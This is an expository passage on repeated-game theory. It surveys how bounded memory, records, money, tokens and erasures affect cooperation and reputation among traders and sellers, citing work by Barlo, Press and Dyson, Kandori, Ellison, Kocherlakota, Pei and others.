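Players who can recognise an agreed pattern may still be unable to enforce it. *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2011) gives an example in which two players take turns exploiting each other and threaten to cheat forever after any departure. If they remember everything, the threat works. Suppose instead that they remember only the last M rounds, that somebody departed exactly M rounds ago, and that play has followed the cycle since. Under the rule, both should still cheat. But the player whose turn it is to suffer does better by being honest once, because the old departure then drops out of memory, every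 remembered round fits the cycle, and the profitable exchange resumes. Changing the rule to let the players return to the cycle at that point only creates the same temptation one round earlier. For every finite M, repeating this change eventually leaves no punishment at all.

Even so, Barlo and colleagues prove a folk theorem for bounded memories, in which patient players can come as close as they like to any payoffs above what each can guarantee itself. Each path of play includes a distinctive sequence of moves that the players repeat every so often, so anyone who sees the sequence knows which path they are on. The plan has to make it worthwhile for the players to perform the sequence. The published version, *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (2016), extends the result to players who randomise. Players need longer memories to get closer to a given set of payoffs.

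*Repeated games with one-memory* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2009) shows that players who remember only the last round can still discipline each other if they have a rich choice of actions. A bargainer who can vary an offer by a fraction of a cent can use those fractions to encode everything that happened before, so erasing all but the last offer would lose very little information. With two players, the result also requires a common punishment that keeps both players' payoffs low at once. With few actions, this code is unavailable, and in some games a one-round memory cannot sustain any efficient outcome, even among very patient players.

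Short memory does more harm when players also can't see each other's moves clearly. The 2011 paper cites work by Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota on a prisoner's dilemma in which players see only a noisy public signal of those moves. If both players must react to the signals in the same way, then for some payoffs permanent defection is the only equilibrium with bounded memory, while unlimited memory allows others.

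Forgetting can even lead players to cooperate in one class of games. Aumann and Sorin (1989) study two-player games of common interest, where one outcome is best for both. If each player faces a small chance that the other follows some rule with a short memory, and neither randomises, they reach that outcome or come close to it. The result does not extend to the trade game, where each trader's favourite outcome is to cheat an honest partner.

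### What a longer memory gains

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, prove that remembering more than the other party is, in one important sense, not an advantage. Suppose Ana's rule uses only the last round, while Ben's uses the last thousand. Then some one-round rule for Ben would give each of them exactly the same average payoff as his thousand-round rule does. Ben can find it by taking his average behaviour after each possible last round. Ana cannot react to the older events that influence Ben's choices, so for her their effect is equivalent to random variation in his play.

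Nothing physical connects one round of a repeated game with the next, so a player has a reason to react to the past only if the opponent does. Press (2012), answering questions about the paper on the website Edge, credits this explanation to the economist Drew Fudenberg.

Equilibria are much easier to check when rules have limited memory, because a rule with n rounds of memory always has a best reply that also uses n rounds and doesn't randomise. For n = 1 in the trade game, that leaves 16 candidates. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), a study of learning algorithms, defines an equilibrium for limited recall as one in which no player gains by switching to another rule with the same recall. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) gives a stronger result for games where each player's move adds a fixed amount to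 each payoff, as in the trade game when α − β = 1. If one player's rule reacts only to the other's last move and there is no discounting, the other has a best reply that makes the same move in every round and so needs no memory.

A player who remembers only the last round can even exploit one who remembers many. Suppose α = 2 and β = 1, and Ana is honest with probability 0.8 after Ben was honest and never after he cheated. If Ben is honest in a fraction f of rounds, Ana is honest in 0.8f of them, and Ben averages 2 × 0.8f − f = 0.6f. He does best by always being honest, which gives him 0.6 per round and Ana 1.2. Press and Dyson call such rules extortionate, because Ana fixes the ratio between the payoffs and Ben can raise his own only by raising hers twice as much. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with a ratio of one.

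Ben's remedy is to refuse, even though this hurts them both, in the hope that Ana will settle for less. Press and Dyson compare this with the ultimatum game. Refusing can work only if Ana is watching and can still change her rule.

The theorem covers only replies to a rule that is already in place, because Ben's equivalent one-round rule depends on the rule Ana is using. It doesn't cover how Ben's memory affects which rule Ana chooses, so it doesn't show that memory is useless in general. In the trust game, an investor facing a trustee who forgets everything gains nothing by reacting to the past, as Press and Dyson's result implies. Yet the trustee's only reason to be honest is the prospect that she will react to it, and that threat is empty because she gains nothing by carrying it out.

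A second limit, which *Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity* (2016) points out, is that the equivalence holds for expected payoffs across all possible histories, not for payoffs after a particular one. Expected payoffs are enough to find ordinary equilibria, but judging whether a threat is credible requires the payoffs after a particular betrayal.

Other work finds an advantage in remembering more. Mailath and Olszewski (2009), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, describe results in which some players' memories grow much faster than others'. Players with long memories can coordinate their moves in patterns that an opponent with a shorter memory cannot detect, and so push that opponent below the payoff it could guarantee itself if their moves were independent. This does not contradict Press and Dyson, because they hold the forgetful player's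 rule fixed, while here that player is trying to choose a good rule but cannot see the pattern it needs to respond to.

### Memory length in evolving populations

Extortion works on a single partner who adapts, but in the same Edge discussion, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak note that it does badly once it spreads. If two players each insist on twice the other's payoff, both end up with nothing. The value of memory in a population, where successful rules spread by imitation, is therefore a separate question from its value against one fixed opponent.

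Glynatsi and colleagues simulated such populations with memories of one, two and three rounds. Longer memory raised cooperation when rules could depend on the order of the partner's moves, but made almost no difference when they could depend only on how often the partner had cooperated. An erasure that keeps a tally of past cooperation but removes the dates could therefore lose most of the benefit of longer memory. People also often react to more than the last round.

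The advantage also depends on how often players make mistakes and how long games last. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, model players on a network who pay a cost to give a neighbour a benefit. On a network where cooperation in single encounters spreads only if the benefit is at least 10 times the cost, the required ratio is lower in endless games without errors. Their formulas put it at 3.4 if players follow fixed responses to the partner's last move, and at about 1.9 if they respond to both players' last moves.

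Any error returns the first figure to 10. Players who only copy or reverse the last move pass each mistake back and forth, so repetition stops helping. Fixed rules that use both players' last moves keep some of their advantage when errors are rare, but frequent errors make repetition harmful. When rules can randomise, errors reduce the benefit more gradually. Sun and colleagues find that remembering two or three rounds helps when another round is likely. Short games have too little history to use, and reacting to the partner's last move alone does better than reacting to both players' moves.

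Remembering one round may still be enough if the population is large and varied. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated endless games with a small minimum error rate. With 100 players and rare mutations, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 players, each with a 1% chance of trying a random new rule at every update, players with one-round memory reached the maximum payoff in all of them. Cooperative populations usually collapse because players drift into forgiving too much, and a mix of rules slows that drift.

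Two rounds of memory were necessary in most snowdrift games, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. The highest joint payoff in these games often comes from taking turns, either by swapping roles every round or by holding them for long stretches. With only one round of memory, play tended to settle on versions of holding roles that fall short of the maximum, and the efficient swapping rule could not then displace them. When Nowak allowed only rules that hardly randomise, two-round memory reached the maximum in all games, while one-round memory failed in most.

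These simulations give every player the same memory span, but erasure can also affect only some players. In *A simple model of cognitive processing in repeated games* (2006), mutations gradually remove players' memories, and with them the ability to punish. Cooperation can continue for a while because players who have forgotten how to punish still cooperate with each other. Once too few punishers remain, a strategy that exploits cooperators can invade.

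## Check what strangers can sustain with records or tokens

Ana and Ben could punish each other because they kept meeting. In a large market, a trader who cheats usually faces somebody else next time. Suppose N traders play the trade game, each with a randomly drawn partner every round. They cannot recognise each other or see what happens in other pairs. Each trader remembers all its own trades but knows nothing about its partner's past.

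### How one cheat spreads

Honest trade can survive even here if victims punish whomever they meet next. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) analysed a rule of this kind, which game theorists call contagion. Every trader starts honest, but once either side cheats in one of its trades, it cheats every later partner. Those partners then start cheating too, until the cheating reaches everyone.

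Take a market of four traders in which Ana cheats Ben in round one. In round two, both of them cheat. With probability 1/3 they meet each other, and the cheating doesn't spread. Otherwise each meets an honest trader, and all four cheat from round three on. If Ana keeps cheating, she can expect 1 honest partner in round one, 2/3 of one in round two, 2/9 in round three and so on. With discounting, these add up to (3 + δ)/(3 − δ), and each is worth α to her. Honesty is at least as good when

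1/(1 − δ) ≥ α(3 + δ)/(3 − δ).

With α = 2, this requires δ to be at least about 0.69, compared with 1/2 when the same two traders always meet.

The number of cheats can at most double each round, so cheating takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone in a market of 1,000. The first cheat can exploit honest partners in the meantime. Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, show that the patience needed to deter the first cheat rises with both the size of the market and the temptation to cheat.

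A victim may also prefer not to pass the cheating on. Suppose α = 1.25, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, and Ben knows that only he and Ana have started cheating. Being honest for one more round lowers his payoff by 0.2 on average. But two times in three he meets an honest trader, who then stays honest a little longer and may become his victim in the next round. That prospect is worth 0.25, so Ben prefers not to punish. Kandori's theorem therefore requires a large β, so that a cheat loses a lot by being honest with another cheat. Camera and Gioffré calculate that β ≥ N − 2 is enough at any δ, but that is 998 in a market of 1,000.

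Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removes this requirement by making the punishment milder. Pei (2023) goes through the argument in *Lecture 16* of a course at Northwestern University. After each round, all traders see the same random number, and if it is high enough they all return to honesty. In the example, such an amnesty after 58% of rounds lowers the weight on continued punishment from 0.9 to 0.38. That is just enough to deter Ana's first cheat, and it cuts Ben's benefit from slowing the spread to about 0.11, less than the 0.2 he loses by doing so. Ellison proves that a suitable amnesty rate exists for any α, β and N if traders are patient enough. This works because one more cheat makes less difference when others are already cheating.

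An amnesty has the same effect as erasing everyone's memory at once and announcing it. Random erasures can make the threat of punishment credible among strangers, although they only weakened it between two traders.

Traders who share no random signal can get the same effect by splitting the rounds into separate games. In the example, they could split them into four, with rounds 1, 5, 9, ... as one game and rounds 2, 6, 10, ... as the next, and punish only within the same game. The next round of each game is four rounds away, so its weight is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. That is high enough to deter Ana and low enough that Ben is willing to punish.

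Amnesties also help after mistakes. Under Kandori's rule, one accidental cheat eventually ends all honest trade, but under Ellison's version trade recovers and stays nearly efficient if mistakes are rare and independent.

### When the victims forget

Contagion requires each trader to remember its own past dealings, though not to know its partner's. If every trader forgets its dealings after each round, a victim treats its next partner as it would have if it had not been cheated. Cheating then brings no later penalty, so everyone cheats in every round, however patient they are.

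Erasing only some traders' memories does less damage. Suppose the forgetful traders are always honest and the rest follow the contagion rule. Once cheating has spread to everyone who can remember, a cheat can still exploit the forgetful. If forgetful traders make up a share m of a trader's possible partners, cheating brings αm per round in the long run, compared with 1 for honesty. Very patient traders therefore stay honest if m is below 1/α, or one half when α = 2. The same limit applied to the rate of random erasures between two patient traders. This arrangement is an equilibrium only in the weaker sense, because it assumes that victims will carry out the punishment.

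### A folk theorem and its opposite

Strangers can sustain much more than honest trade. In 2020, Joyee Deb, Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky proved that the folk theorem also holds for anonymous random matching if the group has a fixed size and all its members are rational and patient enough. The players don't need records or a way to talk, because they can pass information through their moves.

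In *Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2008), players can announce a name before each game, but nobody can verify it. Two players, Jack and Jill, therefore use some of their meetings as signatures to check each other's identity. In these meetings, each makes a move that depends on what happened the last time they met. They randomised their moves then, so nobody else knows the right move now. An impostor who claims to be Jack may get it wrong, and Jill then punishes everyone in Jack's community. Deb compares a player's knowledge of its own past play to a private key. If Jack's memory were erased, he would lose this key and look like an impostor.

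These theorems assume that everyone is rational. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, add "bad types", who cheat in every round whatever happens. If each trader has the same fixed chance of being bad, independently of the others, the average payoff of the rational traders falls towards 0 as the market grows, however patient they are. Their bound is

average payoff ≤ α/min(α − 1, β) × P,

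where P is the probability of the single most likely number of bad types among a trader's possible partners. Take α = 2, β = 1 and a 1% chance that any trader is bad. The rational traders then average at most about 0.25 per round in a market of 1,000, 0.08 in a market of 10,000 and 0.008 in a market of a million. Full cooperation would bring them close to 1.

In this argument, cooperation among strangers is a public good, since a trader's honesty benefits all the others equally. Any rational trader can imitate a bad type, who cheats in every round. To deter this, one extra cheat must noticeably reduce the honesty of the whole market. But a market of 10,000 may have 90 bad types, or 100, or 110. Honesty would have to drop noticeably at each of these numbers, yet the drops can't total more than 100 percentage points. When many numbers are plausible, the drop at most of them must be tiny.

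The two theorems are consistent because they make different assumptions about what the traders know. In the folk theorem, everyone knows that there are no bad types, so a single defection proves that a rational trader has deviated. In the anti-folk theorem, nobody can tell whether an additional defector is a rational trader who deviated or another bad type. Cooperation therefore fails because traders are uncertain how many bad types there are. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that patient traders could still cooperate if they knew the exact number, even a large one. With β = 1 and 100 bad types among 1,001 traders, each rational trader could then average a payoff of about 0.8. The published version, *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), extends the negative result to other games, including one in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

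Smaller groups are less vulnerable because they are more likely to contain no bad types. Under contagion, a group of N very patient traders has an average payoff of (1 − ε)ᴺ, where ε is each trader's chance of being bad. With ε = 1%, this is about 0.37 for a group of 100 and nearly zero for a group of 1,000. If the gains from trade grow in proportion to group size, the best size is about 1/ε, or 100 traders in this example.

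Traders can cooperate in larger groups if they can recognise and talk to each other. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's scheme, each trader keeps a blacklist of known cheats, shares it with its partner before trading, and cheats only those on the list. The patience this requires grows only with the logarithm of the group size N. If traders can recognise each other but not talk, cooperation fails when they are not patient relative to √N, because information about who cheated spreads too slowly. A trader whose memory was wiped would lose its blacklist but could rebuild it from its partners' lists.

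### How little a record can contain

Contagion is also useless when the market is so large that chains of cheated partners never lead back to the cheat. Pei (2024) explains in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* that players in such markets can cooperate only if they have some information about their partners' pasts. A record held outside the traders' own memories can provide this information.

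A record of only the partner's last move can be enough. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and δ = 0.9, and each trader is honest with a partner whose last move was honest and cheats any other partner with probability 5/9. Cheating gains a trader 1 now, whatever the partner does, but raises the chance of being cheated in the next round from 0 to 5/9. A cheated trader loses 2, so the discounted expected loss is 0.9 × 5/9 × 2 = 1. This equals the gain, so traders are always indifferent between honesty and cheating and are willing to follow the rule.

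Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, proves that records of partners' past play can sustain cooperation in this way more generally. Players in this equilibrium act independently of their own past play, so they don't need to remember it. A market of agents with no memory could use the rule if each agent could look up its partner's record.

The equilibrium is fragile because a trader who is equally happy to be honest or to cheat has no reason to incur a cost to learn which to do. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, notes that Takahashi's result fails if checking a record has even a tiny cost, although letting players talk can restore it.

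More robust equilibria depend on how the temptation to cheat an honest partner, α − 1, compares with the loss avoided by cheating a cheat, β. If the record lists only a trader's own moves, later partners cannot tell unprovoked cheating from punishment, so both have the same future consequences. Traders will then be honest with honest partners and still punish cheats only if punishing brings the larger immediate gain, β > α − 1.

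*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) models traders who each see a small random sample of their partner's past moves. A few traders follow fixed rules whatever the payoffs. If β < α − 1, universal cheating is the only equilibrium that survives, however large the sample. If β > α − 1, a sample of two moves is enough for cooperation. All normal traders are then honest if they see no cheating and cheat if they see two or more cheats, while only some cheat if they see exactly one. When α = 2, β = 3 and the fixed-rule traders choose at random, one normal trader in six cheats after seeing a single cheat.

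This mixture is necessary. If everybody forgave a single cheat, a trader could cheat occasionally with little risk that a partner would see two cheats in the same sample. If nobody forgave one, cheating would spread through the market, because every past move appears in two later samples on average, so each cheat would lead to about two more.

*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) models traders who see a partner's full record, which may contain a few errors. It considers only equilibria in which every trader strictly prefers its prescribed move and no matched pair could both do better by agreeing on different moves that neither would want to break. Under these conditions, records of a trader's own moves support cooperation only for some payoffs. If the records also show how partners behaved towards that trader, they support cooperation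 in every version of the trade game, because they show whether a trader who cheated was punishing a partner.

| What the trader can see about a partner | When honest trade can be stable | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One past move | β > α − 1 and α < 2 | Heller and Mohlin |
| Two or more past moves | β > α − 1 | Heller and Mohlin |
| Both sides' moves in two or more past trades | β > 2α − 3 | Heller and Mohlin |
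| Past moves, but only against honest partners | Always | Heller and Mohlin |
| All past moves, with rare errors | β > α − 1, and either α < 2 or β > α(α − 1) | Clark and colleagues |
| Both sides' moves in all past trades, with rare errors | Always | Clark and colleagues |

With α = 2 and β = 1.5, a sample of two moves supports cooperation in Heller and Mohlin's model, but a complete list of a trader's own moves does not support it in Clark and colleagues' model. The larger record seems less effective because Clark and colleagues' stricter model rules out the indifference that Heller and Mohlin rely on when a trader sees exactly one cheat.

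Leaving information out of a record can also help. Heller and Mohlin's best record omits everything a trader did to partners who cheated. Punishing a cheat then doesn't hurt a trader in later deals, so traders are willing to do it for any α and β.

A simple record can be enough to sustain cooperation between strangers if they have the option to walk away. Clark and colleagues add a move that ends the encounter and gives both sides the same low payoff. A trader can use it to punish a partner, but is never tempted to use it on an honest one. A record of a trader's own moves can therefore count cheating against it and ignore the times it walked away.

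Erasing a record has much the same effect as erasing the memories it replaces. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) studies people who play only two games, each with a different partner. Cheating an honest partner in the first game leaves a mark that only the second partner sees. If a clerk sometimes clears the mark before the second game, cheating becomes more attractive, and cooperation falls in every stable equilibrium where some but not all self-interested players cooperate. If the clerk always clears it, every self-interested player cheats.

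Pei (2024) studies players who can delete individual entries from their own records. They can always keep their current standing by deleting the latest entry, so their prospects never get worse. They are honest only when it improves their standing, and once they reach the best standing they can, they always cheat from then on. Players with long enough expected lives therefore cheat almost all the time, however patient they are.

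If players live for an intermediate length of time, some honesty can survive when β < α − 1, the opposite of the condition for records that nobody can edit. In Pei's example, "seniors" have cooperated at least once and now cheat everyone. "Juniors" have not yet cooperated, and they are honest with seniors so that they can become seniors themselves. If players live too long, there are so many seniors that juniors gain too little from becoming one to justify being honest.

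### Money as memory

Kocherlakota (1998), in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, argues that money can serve as a record, just as a list of past actions can. In the opening example, John has apples and wants bananas. Paul wants apples but has no bananas. Paul pays John for the apples, and John uses the money to buy bananas from George.

Now suppose there is no money, but everyone can see all past transactions. John gives Paul the apples as a gift. George sees this and gives John bananas, which he would not have done if John had refused Paul. Everybody ends up with the same fruit as before. The money only showed George that John had already provided something to somebody else.

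*Money is memory* (Kocherlakota, 1996) proves that any allocation feasible with money is also feasible with memory, in a large class of economies where nobody can make binding commitments. Memory here means knowing the full histories of everyone with whom one has had direct or indirect contact. The argument replaces each person's money with a balance on an imaginary balance sheet. Giving raises a person's balance, receiving lowers it, and others give only to people whose balance is high enough. Anyone who knows the full history can work out these balances, so people can respond to them exactly as they would to money. Their incentives are also the same, because the change adds no new way to enforce promises.

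Money cannot always replace memory, because it carries less information than a full history. Suppose John wants to buy something in three successive meetings before he meets anyone who wants his apples. He may run out of money even though he has never refused to give. A seller who knew his history could keep supplying him, but one who sees only that he has no money cannot tell him from someone who never gives. Kocherlakota finds that money can replace memory perfectly in two standard models but much less well in a third, where people search for trading partners.

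The theorem also assumes that people have no lasting private traits that their past transactions could reveal. Without that assumption, full memory can prevent a trade that money allows. In Kocherlakota's example, an insurer that saw every past medical purchase might infer a customer's genetic risk of heart disease and refuse cover, but it would learn almost nothing from the customer's money.

*Money versus Memory II* (Araujo and Camargo, 2009) compares money with more limited records. In its model, a trader who meets a customer can supply a good, but some traders meet no customers in a given round. A record of each partner's last round is enough for the best possible outcome if it shows both what the partner supplied and whether the partner had a chance to supply anything. If the record omits whether the partner had a chance, nobody can distinguish a trader who refused a customer from one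 who had none. Money can then do better than the record, because it also reflects past opportunities to trade.

### How a token helps traders who forget

Kocherlakota's comparison removes public memory but not people's memories of their own dealings. In a market with a limited number of traders, those private memories can sustain exchange without money, because a trader who notices that something went wrong can help punish everyone, as in contagion. *Lack-of-Recall and Centralized Monetary Trade* (Temzelides and Yu, 2004) therefore assumes that traders remember the agreed rules but no past transactions.

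In the model, two groups of traders take turns having plenty and having little. Suppose Ana has 9 units of food in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds, while Ben has the reverse. The food spoils before the next round, and each gets satisfaction equal to the square root of what they eat. Both would be better off eating 5 units every round. But if Ana gives Ben 4 units in round one, neither will know about it in round two, so Ben will have no reason to give anything back. Ana therefore keeps her food, and they never trade.

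Now give Ben a token before the first round. The rule is that whoever has little food and holds the token offers it for 4 units, and whoever has plenty and no token accepts. Ana supplies Ben in round one and receives the token. In round two she has forgotten the trade, but she still has the token, and Ben supplies her to get it back. Supplying food now is worthwhile if eating 5 units in both rounds is at least as good as eating 9 now and 1 in the next:

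√5 + δ√5 ≥ √9 + δ√1, which rearranges to δ ≥ 0.62.

They only have to remember the rule. Ben accepts the token because he will need it in round three, not because he knows that Ana helped him earlier. So a token works only if people expect others to accept it later. Temzelides and Yu point out that there is always another equilibrium in which nobody accepts the token and no trade takes place.

The holder must keep the token outside the memory that is erased. The token must also be scarce, since one that anyone could make would not prove that its holder had supplied anything. Kocherlakota's definition of money therefore requires a fixed supply. A central record of balances could replace the token, although whoever kept it would gain power over the traders.

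Unlike a full history, a token shows only that its holder received it, not from whom, when or in return for what. Ana's token would look the same if she had taken Ben's payment and failed to deliver, so a token suits an exchange in which food and token change hands at the same time. Tokens alone could not have shown which merchants at the Champagne fairs had broken their promises. A trader with no token might have cheated somebody, spent the token honestly or never had a customer. A trader punished by losing a token loses only what it would have bought, while a record of broken promises can turn every future partner against that trader.

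## Work out which reputations survive the erasure

A record of past conduct lets people punish a trader and guess what kind of trader they face, which game theorists call the trader's type. An ordinary type compares payoffs, as Ana and Ben have done so far, while a committed type follows one fixed rule whatever it earns. A trader's reputation is what others believe about its type. Even a slight suspicion that someone is committed can keep traders honest when the threat of punishment cannot.

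### Imitating a committed type

Suppose Ana and Ben will play the trade game exactly 1,000 times and both know it. If each is certain that the other is ordinary, they cheat in every round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) relax that certainty in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Ana now thinks there is a small chance μ that Ben can only play tit-for-tat. Neither discounts the future.

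An ordinary Ben can use this doubt to hide his type. If he cheats in the round after Ana was honest, she learns that he is ordinary, and both then cheat in all the remaining rounds. An early cheat therefore gains him at most α in total. Ana can be honest until he first cheats and then cheat for the rest of the game. With n rounds left, she gets n if he is committed and at worst −β if he is not, so she can expect at least μn − β, which is 9 when μ = 0.1, β = 1 and n = 100. In a long game, honesty is worth the risk for Ana, and Ben shares the gains as long as he acts like the committed type.

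Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone cheats has an upper limit that depends on μ but not on the length of the game. With α = 2, β = 1 and μ = 0.1, an ordinary Ben is certain to play tit-for-tat while more than 82 rounds remain, or for the first 918 rounds of the 1,000. The bound is loose. If Ana were sure that Ben plays tit-for-tat, she would cheat only in the last round, but for α = 1.5 and β = 1 the same method rules out cheating only before the last ten.

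Ana doesn't need to be in doubt. Suppose she knows that Ben is ordinary, but he isn't sure that she knows. Kreps and colleagues find that he will still play tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she will pretend to be deceived because she benefits too. The same reasoning applies when an erasure is in doubt. If Ben betrays Ana and somebody then announces that her memory is gone, he has a reason to return to tit-for-tat as long as he thinks the announcement may be true. She has a reason to play along even if she remembers everything.

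The outcome depends heavily on which committed type people have in mind. *Lecture 9* of the same MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) describes an established shop that faces a known number of possible entrants, one after another. Fighting an entrant costs the shop more than sharing the market, so a shop that everyone knows to be ordinary never fights. Now suppose entrants see a 1% chance that the shop always fights, and each would gain as much from a peaceful entry as it would lose in a fight. Then only the last six might risk entering, whether there are 20 entrants or 2,000. A 1% chance that the shop always shares would not change what anyone does.

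### How quickly an audience learns

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a lower bound on a long-lived player's payoff without solving the game round by round. The player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but sees all earlier play. The opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that they face a type that always takes the action to which the long-lived player would most like to commit. If the long-lived player is patient enough, its payoff in every equilibrium is at least close to what that commitment would bring.

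In one example, a seller earns 2 from every customer who trusts it and spends 1 on each round of honest work, whether or not the customer trusts it. An honest seller with trusting customers gets 1 per round, while a cheat whom nobody trusts gets 0. Customers trust the seller if they think the chance of honest work is above 50%, and at first they think there is only a 1% chance that the seller is the type that is always honest.

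Suppose the seller is honest in every round. Each time a customer thinks the chance of honesty is at most 50% and the seller is honest, the belief that the seller is the always-honest type at least doubles. Starting from 1%, that belief can double only six times without exceeding 100%, so at most six customers will refuse to trust the seller. With δ = 0.99, the seller therefore averages at least 0.88 per round. An ordinary seller can also choose to be honest in every round, so it earns at least this much in any equilibrium and may earn more.

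A seller who forgets each sale as soon as it is over has the same guarantee, because working honestly in every round requires no knowledge of earlier rounds. The argument does require customers to know about earlier sales, since the reputation exists in their memory or in a record they can read. If no customer has that knowledge, each one starts again from 1%, and working honestly in one round earns the seller no trust in the next.

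A seller's reputation can survive occasional erasures of the customers' memory. Each erasure returns their belief to 1%, after which at most six more customers refuse to trust an honest seller, and each refusal lowers the seller's payoff by 2. If an erasure happens once every 100 rounds on average, a very patient seller can still guarantee a payoff of about 0.88 per round. The guarantee becomes worthless if erasures come more often than once every 12 rounds.

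An audience that remembers everything can still misread the record. In the main example of *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026), customers see only noisy reviews of a firm's work. Suppose high effort produces a good review 90% of the time and low effort 50%. A commitment to high effort would be worth 2 per round to the firm, and a patient firm normally gets close to that if customers think it might be committed. But if customers believe a committed firm would get good reviews 91% of the time, the reviews eventually count against even a firm that always makes high effort, because no conduct can produce that rate. Vong proves that a patient firm then gets at most 1.75, the most it could get if everybody knew it was ordinary.

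Customers' mistaken expectations do damage only if no conduct by the firm could produce what they expect, whatever the size of the error. If they associate commitment with 80% good reviews, the firm can match that by exerting high effort three-quarters of the time, and it builds a reputation for doing so. If they expect 91% when the firm can reach only 90%, the mistake does damage only when memory is long, because telling the two rates apart takes thousands of reviews.

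The bound also assumes that each opponent plays only once. A partner who stays for the whole relationship may suspect that the other party will stay honest only until the partner starts to trust it, then betray that trust. Wolitzky explains that honest conduct cannot remove this suspicion, because the partner never sees how the other party would have responded to trust. The bound can therefore fail even if the party building the reputation is far more patient than its partner. When both are equally patient, it can fail even if they want exactly the same outcome.

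### Audiences with short memories

A reputation can wear out even if nobody forgets anything. When customers see only noisy reviews and are nearly certain that a seller is committed, they blame a bad review on bad luck. An ordinary seller can then cheat occasionally without doing much damage to its reputation. Wolitzky describes a theorem by Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson in which these lapses add up until the customers almost surely learn that the seller is ordinary. Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee still holds, because it mostly concerns the early rounds, which the seller weights most heavily.

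Limiting what customers remember can make a reputation last longer. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022), each customer sees only how many times the seller took each action in the last K rounds. Belief can no longer build up from one customer to the next over a long history, so the doubling argument fails. Pei nevertheless proves that a patient seller can secure roughly its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if K is 1.

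The proof relies on the fact that a patient seller never does best by ruining a good reputation and rebuilding it later. A seller whose last K rounds are all honest and one whose only cheat is about to drop out of that window will both have a clean record after an honest round and one cheat on record after a dishonest one. If it is worth being honest to regain a clean record, it is therefore also worth being honest to keep one, provided honesty costs no more when customers are trusting.

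An ordinary seller therefore cheats at most once while its record is clean. Suppose 1% of sellers are always honest, sellers stay in business for 1,000 rounds on average, and customers cannot tell how long a seller has been in business. For every 100 sellers, the honest one has a clean record for about 1,000 rounds, and the 99 ordinary ones cheat while their records are clean at most 99 times in total. A customer who sees a clean record thus has at most a 9% chance of being cheated, and can safely trust the seller.

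Customers with short memories can still deter a seller from cheating, because the seller has to earn back their trust. Suppose K = 1 and customers refuse to trust a seller that cheated in the last round. Cheating saves the seller 1 today, but to restore its record it must then do honest work for a customer who doesn't trust it, which brings −1 instead of 1. Cheating once and then restoring the record is therefore unprofitable if δ is above 1/2, and so is cheating forever. Grim trigger gives the same threshold when α = 2, although here customers remember only one round.

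However, a guaranteed payoff doesn't ensure honest work. Suppose customers trust a seller only if they are at least 80% sure of honest work, and the seller cheats once every K rounds. Each customer sees exactly one cheat among the last K deals, without knowing when it happened, and so expects honest work with probability (K − 1)/K. If K is 10, this is 90%, so every customer trusts the seller, who cheats every tenth one and averages 1.1 per round instead of 1. If K is 4, it is 75%, so a customer who sees one cheat refuses, and the seller cannot profit from the pattern.

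Pei finds that patient sellers are honest in nearly every round of every equilibrium only if K is below a cutoff. If customers need the probability of honesty to be at least x, the cutoff in this kind of game is 1/(1 − x), rounded up to a whole number. The cutoff is 5 in the example, so this near-constant honesty is assured only when customers remember one to four rounds. A longer memory lets more customers punish each cheat, but it gives each of them less reason to do so, because one cheat among many honest deals is weak evidence that the seller will cheat again.

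An operator who cuts the visible history from ten rounds to four would therefore rule out this regular cheating, but cutting it to zero would leave an ordinary seller with no reason to be honest.

These results depend on how much the seller gains by cheating and on what else customers can see. Wolitzky describes a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which the seller gains more by cheating when customers trust it more. The seller always cheats once its last K rounds are clean, and trust then recovers gradually until the seller cheats again. In *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei 2022), customers see the seller's last K actions and at least one earlier customer's choice. In some equilibria, the seller then gets no more than its worst one-shot equilibrium payoff, however patient it is and however large K is. Customers in these equilibria worry that a seller will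 cheat while its record is good and behave well only after losing that record.

### Sellers who delete their own bad entries

A seller may also be able to tamper with what customers remember. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studies a seller who can delete the record of its action at the end of each round, at a cost c smaller than the cost of honest work. An honest type always does honest work and never deletes a record. Customers see the records that remain, but not how many the seller has deleted or how long it has been in business.

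If customers are certain that the seller is ordinary, the seller is never honest. Like the traders who could edit their own records, a seller with the best possible standing would always cheat. Customers would not trust that standing, so no seller would work towards it.

Even a small chance that a seller is an honest type restores some good conduct, because a longer clean record is then evidence of honesty. An honest seller adds an entry each round, while a seller who cheats and deletes the entry adds none, so honest sellers build longer records over the same number of rounds.

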